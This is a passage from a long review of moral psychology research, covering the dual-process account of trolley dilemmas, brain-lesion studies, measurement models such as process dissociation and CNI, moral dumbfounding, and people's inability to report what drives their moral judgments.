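Three more studies reported similar results by 2011. In one, the patients also sweated less than healthy people when they considered personally harming someone, which suggests a weaker emotional response. Patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue in the front of the brain, show the same leaning. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review from February 2026, found it consistently and attributed it to blunted emotion and empathy rather than a general failure of planning and self-control. The leaning was especially strong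 in dilemmas that cause healthy people little conflict.

The patient studies are good evidence for the dual-process account's claim that emotion drives refusals. But as Kahane (2012) points out in *On the Wrong Track*, they don't support its separate claim that controlled reasoning drives approvals. A person may approve of killing the hostage because she has reasoned carefully about the children, or because the killing doesn't trouble her much. Healthy people can differ in this way too. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, those who felt less concern for others gave more consequentialist answers.

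The emotional half of the account is also complicated. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. The 2008 review *The role of social cognition in decision making* concluded that a simple change in emotional responsiveness could not explain both this result and the patients' responses to moral dilemmas, though it noted that the game used real money while the dilemmas were imaginary.

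Moll and de Oliveira-Souza raised another objection soon after the study by Koenigs and colleagues appeared. The patients' brain damage extended beyond the emotional areas into the front part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which had been more active in Greene's 2004 scans when people gave consequentialist answers. If that area produces such answers, the patients should have given fewer of them. Greene replied that the area helps people suppress an aversion, so patients who feel no aversion do not need it. He said that weighing costs and benefits depends on a neighbouring area that the damage had spared. His critics pointed out that the 2004 scans had not linked this second area to consequentialist answers in difficult dilemmas.

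Greene's reply is coherent, but he needed independent evidence for the division of labour he described. His later work with Amitai Shenhav further complicated the account by proposing that the ventromedial area itself combines emotion and calculation into an overall verdict. If that is right, the patients may still have the relevant feelings but fail to use them. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) described the area's precise function as still underspecified.

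### Damage that makes people refuse

*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) found that patients with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala approved of fewer sacrifices than healthy people did. In Greene's scans, the amygdala had been more active during personal dilemmas, so one might have expected these patients to approve of more. The study compared five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic disorder that had caused this damage on both sides of the brain, with 11 healthy people from the same region, matched for age, IQ, religion and social background.

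All 11 healthy participants said they would throw the switch to save five people, but none of the five patients did. Across all the dilemmas about sacrificing somebody, the patients' approval rate was 61 percentage points lower, and every patient approved less often than every healthy participant. The patients would not sacrifice one person in a vaccine test even to save millions. They answered non-moral questions normally, so they had not simply become reluctant to say yes. Most of them also supported a vaccination policy that would make a few people ill while protecting many others, so they could accept some harm for a greater benefit.

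van Honk and colleagues explain this by drawing on experiments with rodents. The basolateral amygdala helps an animal to choose an action for the sake of its expected outcome, whereas the central-medial part, which was intact in these patients, supports habitual responses to the action itself. Damage to the basolateral part might therefore weaken the appeal of saving lives, and might also remove a restraint on the aversion to killing. Greene favours the second possibility, and attributes the patients' refusals to dominant emotional responses. But they refused to throw a switch as firmly as they refused to push, and his own account holds that the switch arouses little aversion. It is easier to explain their answers by saying that the five lives had lost their pull.

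The sample was only five patients from one part of South Africa, though the difference was very large. Related evidence about the hippocampus, which people use to remember events and imagine scenes, is less consistent. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people and showed stronger bodily signs of emotion. Another team that year found no general abnormality in such patients' moral judgments, though a few approved of sacrifices unusually often.

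Damage to one part of the brain makes people approve of more sacrifices, while damage to another makes them approve of fewer. When damage to one area impairs one ability but not a second, and damage to another area does the opposite, neuropsychologists call the pattern a double dissociation and often infer that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, argues that Greene's account relies on this kind of inference and so assumes that the brain contains modules, each with its own location and function. Many neuroscientists now prefer to describe the brain as one interconnected system whose networks form and change over time. If they are right, Bammel argues, we can still speak of relative differences between kinds of moral judgment, but no longer of two processes in two distinct systems.

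The argument is conditional, since Bammel does not try to show that the brain lacks modules. Greene can also give up some of what Bammel attributes to him. In a 2014 footnote, he wrote that the "core difference" between the processes is the type of processing, and that a computer could run both on a single system. But he added that they typically occupy distinct locations in the brain, and he needs something like this to be true to learn about the processes from patients with damage to particular areas. Bammel's challenge therefore matters more if Greene relies heavily on those patients.

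### What a yes or no can measure

All of these studies count approval of a sacrifice as consequentialist and refusal as deontological. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this practice rests on three untested assumptions: that people use no other kind of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same option, and that people never make mistakes in applying it. An even split over the switch case, for example, could mean that half the participants reasoned about outcomes and half about duties, that all of them cared only about outcomes but often made mistakes, or that they answered at random.

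Process dissociation deals with part of this problem by giving people two versions of each dilemma. Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, describe a firefighter who can save five people only by smashing a wall, which will trap and kill someone else. In one version the five would otherwise die, so a concern for outcomes favours smashing the wall. In the other they would only be injured, so both a concern for outcomes and an objection to killing favour leaving it alone.

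Suppose that three people each answer ten dilemmas in both versions:

| | Refuses when lives are at stake | Refuses when only injuries are at stake | Sensitivity to outcomes (U) | Rejection of harm (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Clara | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.8 |

U is the difference between the two refusal rates, so Anna's is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Under the model's assumptions, outcomes settle her answer 60 per cent of the time. D is the share of the remaining cases in which she rejects the harm, which is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Ben would kill as readily to prevent injuries as to prevent deaths, so his approvals reflect a weaker objection to killing rather than any weighing of outcomes. A traditional test misses this difference between him and Anna because it uses only the version where lives are at stake, in which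 each approves of seven sacrifices and they look equally consequentialist.

People like Ben matter for interpreting the research on personality. Conway and colleagues report that psychopathic traits go with lower scores on both measures. They also found that U and D can change separately. When the person the firefighter would trap had started the fire for fun, participants' D scores fell but their U scores did not change significantly. Still, they warn that the scores describe patterns of answers, and that several psychological processes may contribute to each.

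Another limit of the method is that Clara's very high D score may reflect a preference for doing nothing rather than an objection to killing. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds dilemmas in which a moral norm *requires* action, and estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). If Clara acts in two cases out of ten regardless of the consequences and of whether a norm forbids or requires action, her C and N are both zero and her I is 0.8, which means that norms did not influence her refusals.

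The correction changed an important result. In 2013, Conway and Gawronski had found, using process dissociation, that distraction made people less sensitive to outcomes, as Greene would predict. With the CNI model, Gawronski and colleagues found that distraction only made people more inclined to do nothing. The course notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* point out that this result is also a puzzle for Greene's critics. If distraction makes people reluctant to act, the distracted participants of Bago and De Neys should have been slow to approve of sacrifices, but most approved at once. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, which also used the CNI model, found that reflecting on their reasons made people more sensitive to norms, though Greene associates that sensitivity with the automatic process.

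Quinlan and Cohen object that these models keep the assumptions they were supposed to remove. A researcher still has to decide in advance which answer someone who cares about outcomes would give. And if Anna cares about outcomes but misjudges one of the cases, the model counts her mistake as a lack of concern. They are right that the models cannot establish that there are two processes. But comparisons like that of Anna and Ben remain useful, because their answers show the difference between them without a model.

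### Approving a sacrifice and caring about everyone

Even someone like Anna need not be thinking as a consequentialist. Kahane notes that people who approve of pushing the man almost always call it permissible rather than required when researchers offer both options. A strict utilitarian, who holds that we must always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, would call it required. Kahane also predicted that very few people would push one man to save two, although this would still save more lives than it took. He suggests that most of those who approve accept a modest reason to reduce harm and decide that it outweighs the objection in this case. People ordinarily weigh duties against each other in this way, but utilitarians reject doing so.

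In 2015, Kahane and colleagues reported that people who more often approved of sacrificing some people to save others were no more inclined towards other typical utilitarian views, such as that we should give up a great deal to help distant strangers. Psychologists now often distinguish instrumental harm (willingness to hurt some people to benefit more) from impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone). In *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019), Capraro, Everett and Earp encouraged participants to rely on emotion instead of reason, which lowered their support for instrumental harm but not for impartial beneficence. So even if reasoning helps people accept the push, it may not lead them towards consequentialism in general.

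Kahane suggests that some consequentialist answers may seem to require effort because they are counterintuitive, rather than because they are consequentialist. Refusing to tell a small lie that would spare somebody great pain is a deontological choice, but many people would have to overcome an intuition to make it. In a brain-imaging study, he and his colleagues found that counterintuitive judgments had similar neural correlates whether they were utilitarian or deontological.

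People's answers to dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what they would do. In a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful but non-lethal shock, and could press a button to divert it to a single mouse. Sixteen per cent did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent of those who only read about the situation. Participants' answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it.

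### Values attached to actions and to outcomes

Fiery Cushman, who had worked with Greene on the personal-force experiments, proposed in 2013 that the two processes differ in what they assign value to. His theory comes from research on learning. A model-free system assigns value directly to an action based on what followed similar actions in the past. A model-based system values an action by the results it is expected to have. A driver who reaches for the gear stick in a car without one is relying on the model-free system, while a driver who plans a new route round a closed road is relying on the model-based system.

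In the footbridge case, pushing a person has acquired a strongly negative value because shoving people has usually led to pain, anger and punishment. But the model-based system predicts that the push would save four more people than it would kill. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, from the same set of course notes, quotes Cushman's claim that the contrast between "action- and outcome-based valuation" explains why moral dilemmas involve conflict.

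This theory has several advantages over Greene's original version. It treats both sides as involving emotion, since a person must care about the five for their deaths to count. It also explains why people recoil from firing a fake gun at somebody, which personal force could not. They recoil even though they know nobody will be hurt, because the action resembles ones they have learned to avoid. The theory also fits the patients of van Honk and colleagues, if they had lost the ability to choose an action for its results.

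It is less clear how a system that learns from experience would acquire an aversion to pushing a man off a bridge, since almost nobody has done this. The aversion would have to spread from milder cases, such as childhood fights, and the theory would need to predict how far it spreads. Greene's suggestion that the aversion is innate avoids this problem, but it would not explain the fake gun so easily, since guns are a recent invention.

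*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, including Cushman, 2020) supplies some of the best remaining evidence that reasoning favours consequentialist answers. Greene emphasises its finding that people who give these answers also tend to do better on non-moral problems that have a clearly rational solution. Such correlations have held up better than attempts to change people's answers by hurrying them or prompting them to reflect. But they do not show that the participants reasoned their way to any particular verdict, since people who are good at reasoning may differ from others in many ways, including how strongly they react to imagined violence.

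A simpler possibility is that a single process compares the options. Cohen, one of the dual-process account's two recent critics, has developed a theory of this kind, in which people choose according to how much they value whoever is on each side. Conway and colleagues mention evidence that how much people value individuals, from chimpanzees to their own mothers, is tightly linked to both their choices and their response times. But the switch and footbridge cases both have five strangers on one side and one on the other, so the theory needs another factor to explain why people answer them differently.

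### The same cases in other countries

Most of these experiments used Western participants, so their results might not hold elsewhere. In 2022, Bago and a large group of collaborators repeated Greene's personal-force experiments in 45 countries. People in all three clusters of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern) judged a sacrifice more harshly when it required personal force. Greene had also found that personal force matters mainly when the agent intends the harm as a means. That result held up in the Western cluster, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive.

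Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in each case, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups were more willing to throw the switch than to push. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English ones to throw the switch, and had a larger gap between what they would do and what they thought others would accept. Jiang and Harvey infer that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what other people would think. The 42-country survey also found less support for sacrifice in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

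They also replaced the deaths in some of the dilemmas with injuries with no lasting effects. Neither group was more willing to push in these versions, though people might be expected to feel less aversion to causing an injury than a death. Greene's account makes no definite prediction here, since the push itself may set off the response whatever happens to the man afterwards.

The cross-cultural work therefore shows that the effect of personal force is not limited to the West. Like Greene's own questionnaires, it provides little evidence that two processes are responsible. People everywhere might share an innate aversion or a set of unconscious rules, or they might all have been scolded for shoving as children, and any of these could produce the same ordering of the cases.

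### What can still be relied on

Quinlan and Cohen believe that the usual methods could never have refuted the dual-process account, because researchers build it into the way they classify answers and can explain away any result that does not fit. If distraction has no effect, for example, researchers can always say that the dilemma did not trigger the emotional response. This criticism is partly right, as the dispute over Koenigs's patients showed, but it goes too far. The account made a prediction about speed, and Greene gave up that prediction after it failed.

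The results of the patient studies also need explaining if we describe the answers neutrally as Option A and Option B, as Quinlan and Cohen recommend. Patients with ventromedial damage choose the sacrifice more often than healthy people, and the patients with basolateral amygdala damage chose it much less often. A single process that compares the options could perhaps explain these differences, but it would have to draw on different parts of the brain to weigh the reasons against the killing and the reasons for the rescue. That would preserve much of Greene's idea.

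In an argument about ethics, it is therefore safe to assume that personal force makes people judge a sacrifice more harshly and that emotional responses contribute to many refusals. It is less certain that a concern for outcomes depends on partly separate processes. People who approve of the push have not necessarily thought harder than those who refuse, since many approve immediately and some may simply be less troubled by the killing.

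## Evidence that people cannot report what drives their moral judgments

Greene and his colleagues found the effect of personal force by comparing ratings from people who had read different versions of the footbridge story. Each participant read only one version, so none could have noticed the pattern. Other researchers have asked people why they judge as they do and compared their explanations with what seems to have caused the judgments.

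A moral judgment is opaque if the person making it cannot tell by introspection what produced it. Suppose a teacher catches two pupils copying homework and punishes the first more harshly only because the second cried. If she has no idea why she treated them differently, she shows inarticulacy. If she sincerely says that the first pupil copied more, although that played no part in her decision, she is doing what psychologists call confabulation. If she learns that the tears influenced her and protests that crying should make no difference, she disowns the real cause.

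Any of these can be true without the others. Few English speakers can state the rule for ordering adjectives that makes them say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but they readily accept it when they hear it. The teacher may know that tears sway her and disapprove of it. So a study showing that people cannot state what moved them does not by itself show that they would disown it, and their verdict conflicts with their own standards only if they would.

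### Invented reasons for ordinary choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which was not about morality. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked people which pair was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered.

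Shoppers who cited quality were confabulating, since the stockings were identical. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that viewing order, rather than position itself, influenced the choice, with people looking from left to right and favouring the stockings they saw last. The shoppers did not mention viewing order.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they often infer a sensible reason, as an onlooker would, rather than looking inward. This often gives the right answer, because people often do things for sensible reasons. A man who says he dropped the pan because it was hot is probably right, whether or not he observed the cause in his own mind.

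People had no good reason to prefer one pair of the stockings over another, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Moral cases usually involve many reasons for a judgment, so researchers had to write stories that removed the usual ones to test whether people could maintain a moral judgment without any.

### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) had an interviewer ask students whether the acts in certain stories were wrong, then argue against the reasons they gave. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex just once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory eats part of a corpse. If a student brought up inbreeding, the interviewer would point out that the couple had used contraception.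 The students also discussed one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, which has obvious reasons on both sides.

Haidt and his colleagues used the term moral dumbfounding for "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 per cent of the students approved of the siblings' behaviour at the start of the interview and 32 per cent at the end. About two-thirds therefore still condemned it, and many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

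The study was influential but very small, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Royzman and his colleagues count 31 participants, all from the University of Virginia, while McHugh (2018) counts 30. The final figure of 68 per cent also does not measure dumbfounding, since a student could go on condemning the siblings because she thought the interviewer's arguments were bad.

Royzman and his colleagues suspected that many students did not believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping the secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for nobody coming to any harm.

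They then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, so they met the original standard for being dumbfounded. But all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm was possible.

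Some of the students had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. The most common was that the siblings *could* have harmed themselves emotionally. One can think Julie and Mark were wrong to take that risk even though no harm resulted, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also looks to people's reasons, and not only their feelings, to explain dumbfounding.

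In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and his colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Fourteen believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Only four of these condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four said he had only been reporting what society thinks, one changed her verdict, and one gave up the principle about harm, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

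Cillian McHugh and his colleagues think this count is far too low. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), participants admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of interview responses, and the figures in two later computer tasks were 20 and 16 per cent. People feel less social pressure at a computer than with an interviewer, so politeness is unlikely to explain all of these answers. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found dumbfounding in non-Western samples too.

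The main objection in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) is that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced one's verdict. In the paper's example, two friends are deciding whether to go swimming. Pat doesn't want to go because getting changed and dried is a bother. John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but he had made up his mind before he heard it.

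To test the objection, McHugh and his colleagues gave the story of Julie and Mark to 110 people and asked them to explain their verdicts in their own words. Twenty later chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Under Royzman's rules, which exclude anyone who accepts a suitable principle about harm or norms, only 14 participants remained, and none was dumbfounded. McHugh and his colleagues excluded people only if they had also mentioned the principle in their own explanations. This left 52 people, of whom eight, or 15 per cent, were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 12 had accepted a principle that Royzman would have treated as a reason to condemn it, so accepting such a principle does not settle a person's verdict.

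However, failing to mention a reason at once doesn't show that it had no influence. A person may condemn the siblings because she expects them to regret it, without thinking to write that down. Kurt Gray and his colleagues also found in 2014 that people readily see harm in supposedly victimless acts that they consider wrong. Royzman's students may have believed in the harm because they had already condemned the act, in which case their talk of harm was confabulation rather than their real reason. The experiments did not establish whether the belief or the condemnation came first.

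Even a truly dumbfounded person may be right about what drives her verdict. She may be applying the rule that siblings should not have sex without being able to justify that rule, just as most people would struggle to say why suffering is bad. To show that people don't know which principle they are using, researchers must first find out which principle that is.

### Three principles and how people explain them

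*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three moral principles using pairs of stories that differed in one respect. According to the action principle, harming someone by acting is worse than causing the same harm by doing nothing. According to the intention principle, harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm merely foreseen as a side effect. According to the contact principle, harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

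Four of their stories concern a runaway railway car that will kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the car's path, and the man's body stops the car. Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but lets him fall. Frank pushes the man off with his own hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the car onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, with Dennis the intention principle, and with Frank the contact principle.

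The researchers analysed answers from 332 website visitors, who rated each story on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. The researchers then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain the difference. An explanation counted as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The table gives the share of the 526 explanations under each heading, and some fell under more than one.

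| What the explanation did | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that could not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or blamed a slip | 10% | 29% | 32% |

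The results for the intention principle are evidence that people often cannot explain their moral judgments. Fewer than a third of the explanations were sufficient, even though the standard for sufficiency was generous and the researchers had shown people both stories.

There was some evidence that people disowned the contact principle. One person admitted to having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". But only 13 per cent of the explanations denied that there was a moral difference between the two cases. Denials were slightly more common for the intention principle, but many of those people may not have noticed how the cases differed. If so, they were not disowning the principle, because they had not identified it as a cause of their judgments.

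The last row may contain confabulations. Some people claimed to have clicked the wrong button, or to have assumed that a harm would not happen although the story said it would. Cushman and his colleagues checked whether these explanations reflected a steady rate of honest mistakes. People gave such explanations for 9 per cent of all the intention and contact pairs they had judged, but for only 5 per cent of the action pairs. This suggests that people sometimes invented an excuse when they could not find a reason. It doesn't show how often, since some may really have clicked the wrong button.

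An explanation that counted as sufficient could also be wrong about the cause. Frank touches the man and Evan doesn't, but Frank also uses his own muscles to push him over, which is called personal force. Greene and his colleagues later found that touching made no significant difference to people's judgments once they separated it from personal force. People who said they objected to Frank's touching the man correctly described a difference between the stories, but may have picked the wrong one as the reason for their judgment.

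### The larger web survey

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used the same website to collect answers from about 5,000 people. Eighty-nine per cent thought it permissible for a passenger to turn a train away from five people and towards one, while 11 per cent thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge to save five.

The researchers asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why, and received 597 responses. They set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions to the stories, for example that a man's body could not stop a train. Sufficient explanations made up 30 per cent of the remaining 330. The figure was 41 per cent among people who had read moral philosophy and 27 per cent among the rest.

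The 30 per cent figure for sufficient explanations depends heavily on excluding so many responses. If all of those responses count as failures, the figure falls to about 17 per cent, and if all of them count as true reports of people's thinking, it rises to about 61 per cent, which is too high because some were blank. In the experiments on Julie and Mark, people often rejected parts of the story that seemed unbelievable, which is a reason to take added assumptions seriously.

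The researchers also counted an explanation as insufficient if it appealed to the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without saying why the cases deserved different treatment. This is a fair criticism of the explanation as a justification. But if Greene's dual-process account is right, concern for the number of lives drove the first verdict and aversion to killing drove the second. These people may therefore have reported roughly accurately what moved them, and lacked only a principle to reconcile the two verdicts.

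A second pair of stories isolates the intention principle more cleanly. Ned can throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track, where it will hit a man whose body will slow it enough for five others to escape. Oscar can do the same, but the man on his side track is standing in front of a heavy object, which will slow the train. Only Ned needs the man's body to save the five. Among people who saw one of these stories first, 56 per cent thought Ned's act permissible and 72 per cent thought Oscar's was.

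Hardly anyone who saw both stories in one session judged them differently. To find people who did, Hauser and his colleagues wrote to participants who had condemned Ned or approved of Oscar, and showed them the other story an average of 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 now condemned Ned and approved of Oscar. The researchers discarded these participants' unclear explanations, and three of the remaining 23 were sufficient.

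This is the lowest rate in either survey, but also the least reliable. The sample is tiny, and the method could have included people whose opinions had changed over the 20 weeks. Someone whose view of throwing switches in general had changed would have no principle to report. Such changes cannot explain the difference between 56 and 72 per cent, because it comes from people's first answers. That difference shows that the man's role affected some verdicts, but not that those people were unable to report its effect.

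### Whether people use the principles they state

Most people in the 2006 survey could state the action principle. In *Judgment before principle*, Cushman, Murray and colleagues (2011) tested whether people consciously apply it by scanning 35 people's brains while they read 12 stories about harmful acts and 12 about harmful omissions. In one story, which Brown University (2011) published, a figure skater named Kelly is competing with Jesse for the last place on an Olympic team. She sees Jesse's skates on a counter and realises that she could loosen the screws. Other participants read a version in which Kelly knowingly fails to prevent a harm. No participant read both versions, so they couldn't compare them directly.

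If people apply an explicit rule that acts are worse than omissions, those who distinguish most sharply between the two should show the most activity in brain areas that support controlled reasoning. If the distinction is automatic, the most activity should appear in those who treat acts and omissions alike, because they have to overcome their first response.

The scans supported the second prediction. On a five-point scale, participants rated acts an average of 0.3 points worse than omissions, and they differed from one another mainly in how harshly they judged omissions. Omissions also produced more activity than acts did in a network of brain areas used for controlled reasoning. People with more of this extra activity distinguished less between acts and omissions. The relation was negative in all nine regions examined, but was significant by itself in only two. In the right dorsolateral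 prefrontal cortex, the correlation was −0.39.

This correlation was based on only 29 participants, after the researchers excluded six people with poor scans, and it doesn't show what the extra activity was for. To see an omission as harmful, a person must think about what would have happened if the agent had acted. Participants who thought harder about this may have condemned omissions more, without suppressing any automatic response. A lack of visible effort also doesn't mean that no explicit rule is involved, since people can apply a familiar rule with little effort.

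The scans also provide little direct evidence about opacity, because an automatic judgment need not be opaque. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without thinking and can still say why she braked. But the scans do weaken the inference that people who can state a principle reasoned from it. People who saw the two stories side by side may have worked out the action principle on the spot, as an onlooker could have. On Nisbett and Wilson's view, people usually explain themselves this way, and here it happened to give a correct answer.

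### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a way to ask people to explain opinions they had not expressed. They gave 160 people in a Swedish park a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with abstract moral principles, and the rest with statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be able to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

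A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page carried some of the statements. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing reversed versions of the same statements but leaving the ratings in place. A participant who had strongly agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

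Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent accepted at least one. Three independent raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of what participants had said and agreed unanimously that 53 per cent of them had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People with more extreme ratings noticed the change more often, but even those who chose an endpoint of the scale missed it about a third of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice it than anyone else. To make corrections easy, Hall and his colleagues told participants that they had no political agenda. They also counted a reversal as detected if a participant claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong.

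People who had just said that surveillance should be forbidden and then argued for allowing it were confabulating, in the sense that their argument could not accurately explain their original answer. But they may have been honestly explaining an opinion they had just formed. Many of the questions were difficult, and someone who can see both sides may find the reversed statement persuasive when she reads it. The experiment therefore shows that people can fluently explain an answer without remembering what led them to it, or even what the answer was. The same flexibility may not extend to pushing a man off a footbridge, which most people reject without feeling that the question is close.

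### Feelings first, or unconscious rules

Haidt explains findings like these with his social intuitionist model, in which an intuition comes first and reasons follow. Someone who hears about Julie and Mark feels a flash of revulsion and immediately judges that they did wrong. If asked why, she searches for arguments as a lawyer does for a client, with the conclusion already fixed. The model is social because her arguments may still influence others. If she describes what the secret could do to a family, a friend may have a new intuition and change his verdict. Haidt accepts that people can also reason their way to a verdict alone, or find a new intuition by looking at a case from another side, but he thinks they seldom do.

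The rival theory, moral grammar, holds that people apply unconscious rules. John Mikhail, Hauser and others developed it from a comparison Rawls drew with Chomsky's work on language. According to the theory, people who hear about Ned first work out, unconsciously, what he causes and what he intends. They recognise that the man's death is part of Ned's plan for saving the five. An unconscious rule against using harm as a means then leads them to judge that Ned acts wrongly, and any emotion may come afterwards. People cannot state this rule, just as they cannot state the rule for ordering adjectives.

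Both theories predict that people will struggle to explain their moral judgments, so evidence that they do does not favor either theory. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes the first challenge to Kohlberg's tradition as the claim that moral judgments come from rapid, unconscious processes. Whether those processes are emotional is a separate question.

Some of the evidence counts against the view that emotion alone drives moral judgments. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, so an aversion to pushing people cannot explain why some participants judged them differently. To explain the difference by emotion, Haidt would have to say that people feel worse about Ned, and they could hardly do so unless some part of the mind had already registered his plan. In Royzman's third study, students' disgust at the story of Julie and Mark, which was supposed to be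 the best case for emotion, did not significantly predict their verdicts once he and his colleagues controlled for whether the students expected the relationship to suffer. Hall and his colleagues add that people with strong gut feelings about an issue should have felt that the reversed statements were wrong.

The moral grammar proposal has problems too. Judgments of Ned and Oscar differed modestly, and Greene's experiments with similar switch cases found no significant difference. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects affect how people think about events even outside morality. They offer evidence that this is how the distinctions influence moral judgment. The rules might then belong to a general capacity for understanding what people do and why, with no need for a special moral grammar. Cushman and Greene (2011)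 note that some of the patterns are present by early childhood, which makes it unlikely that people learn them as explicit principles, but this fits either proposal.

The theories could also be combined. Hauser and his colleagues allow that an unconscious analysis of causes and intentions might set off an emotion, which then produces the verdict. If Cushman and his colleagues are right about the scans of people judging omissions, controlled reasoning changes some ordinary verdicts, so neither theory can fully explain moral judgment.

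It would help to know whether people accept or reject the intention principle when told that it drove their judgments. The surveys could not establish this because so few participants had identified the principle. If people follow it unconsciously, much as they follow the rules of their language, they might recognise it as their own, or they might reject it, as some people rejected the contact principle. Hauser and his colleagues considered offering participants a choice of principles, but objected that picking the right one might only show that people are good at rationalising. That objection is sound if the aim is to discover what caused the verdict, but we could still learn from people's answers whether they disown the principle.

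## Whether hidden grounds make a moral judgment unjustified

Suppose a member of a hospital's ethics committee reads a plan to test a new drug on prisoners and immediately feels that it is wrong, but can't say why. Her colleagues rebut every reason she offers, and she still votes against the plan. One of them might object that she isn't entitled to her opinion, because nobody is entitled to a belief they can't check. If she doesn't know what her opinion rests on, she can't tell whether it rests on a good reason or on her dislike of the doctor who wrote the plan.

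One objection is that a person's moral judgment is unjustified if she cannot inspect its grounds, even without evidence that she is wrong in this case or often wrong in general. This objection would apply widely, since surveys by Cushman, Hauser and their colleagues suggest that many people cannot state the principles behind some of their verdicts. But it assumes that people must be able to inspect the grounds of their beliefs for those beliefs to be justified, and philosophers disagree about that.

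### Reliability and access

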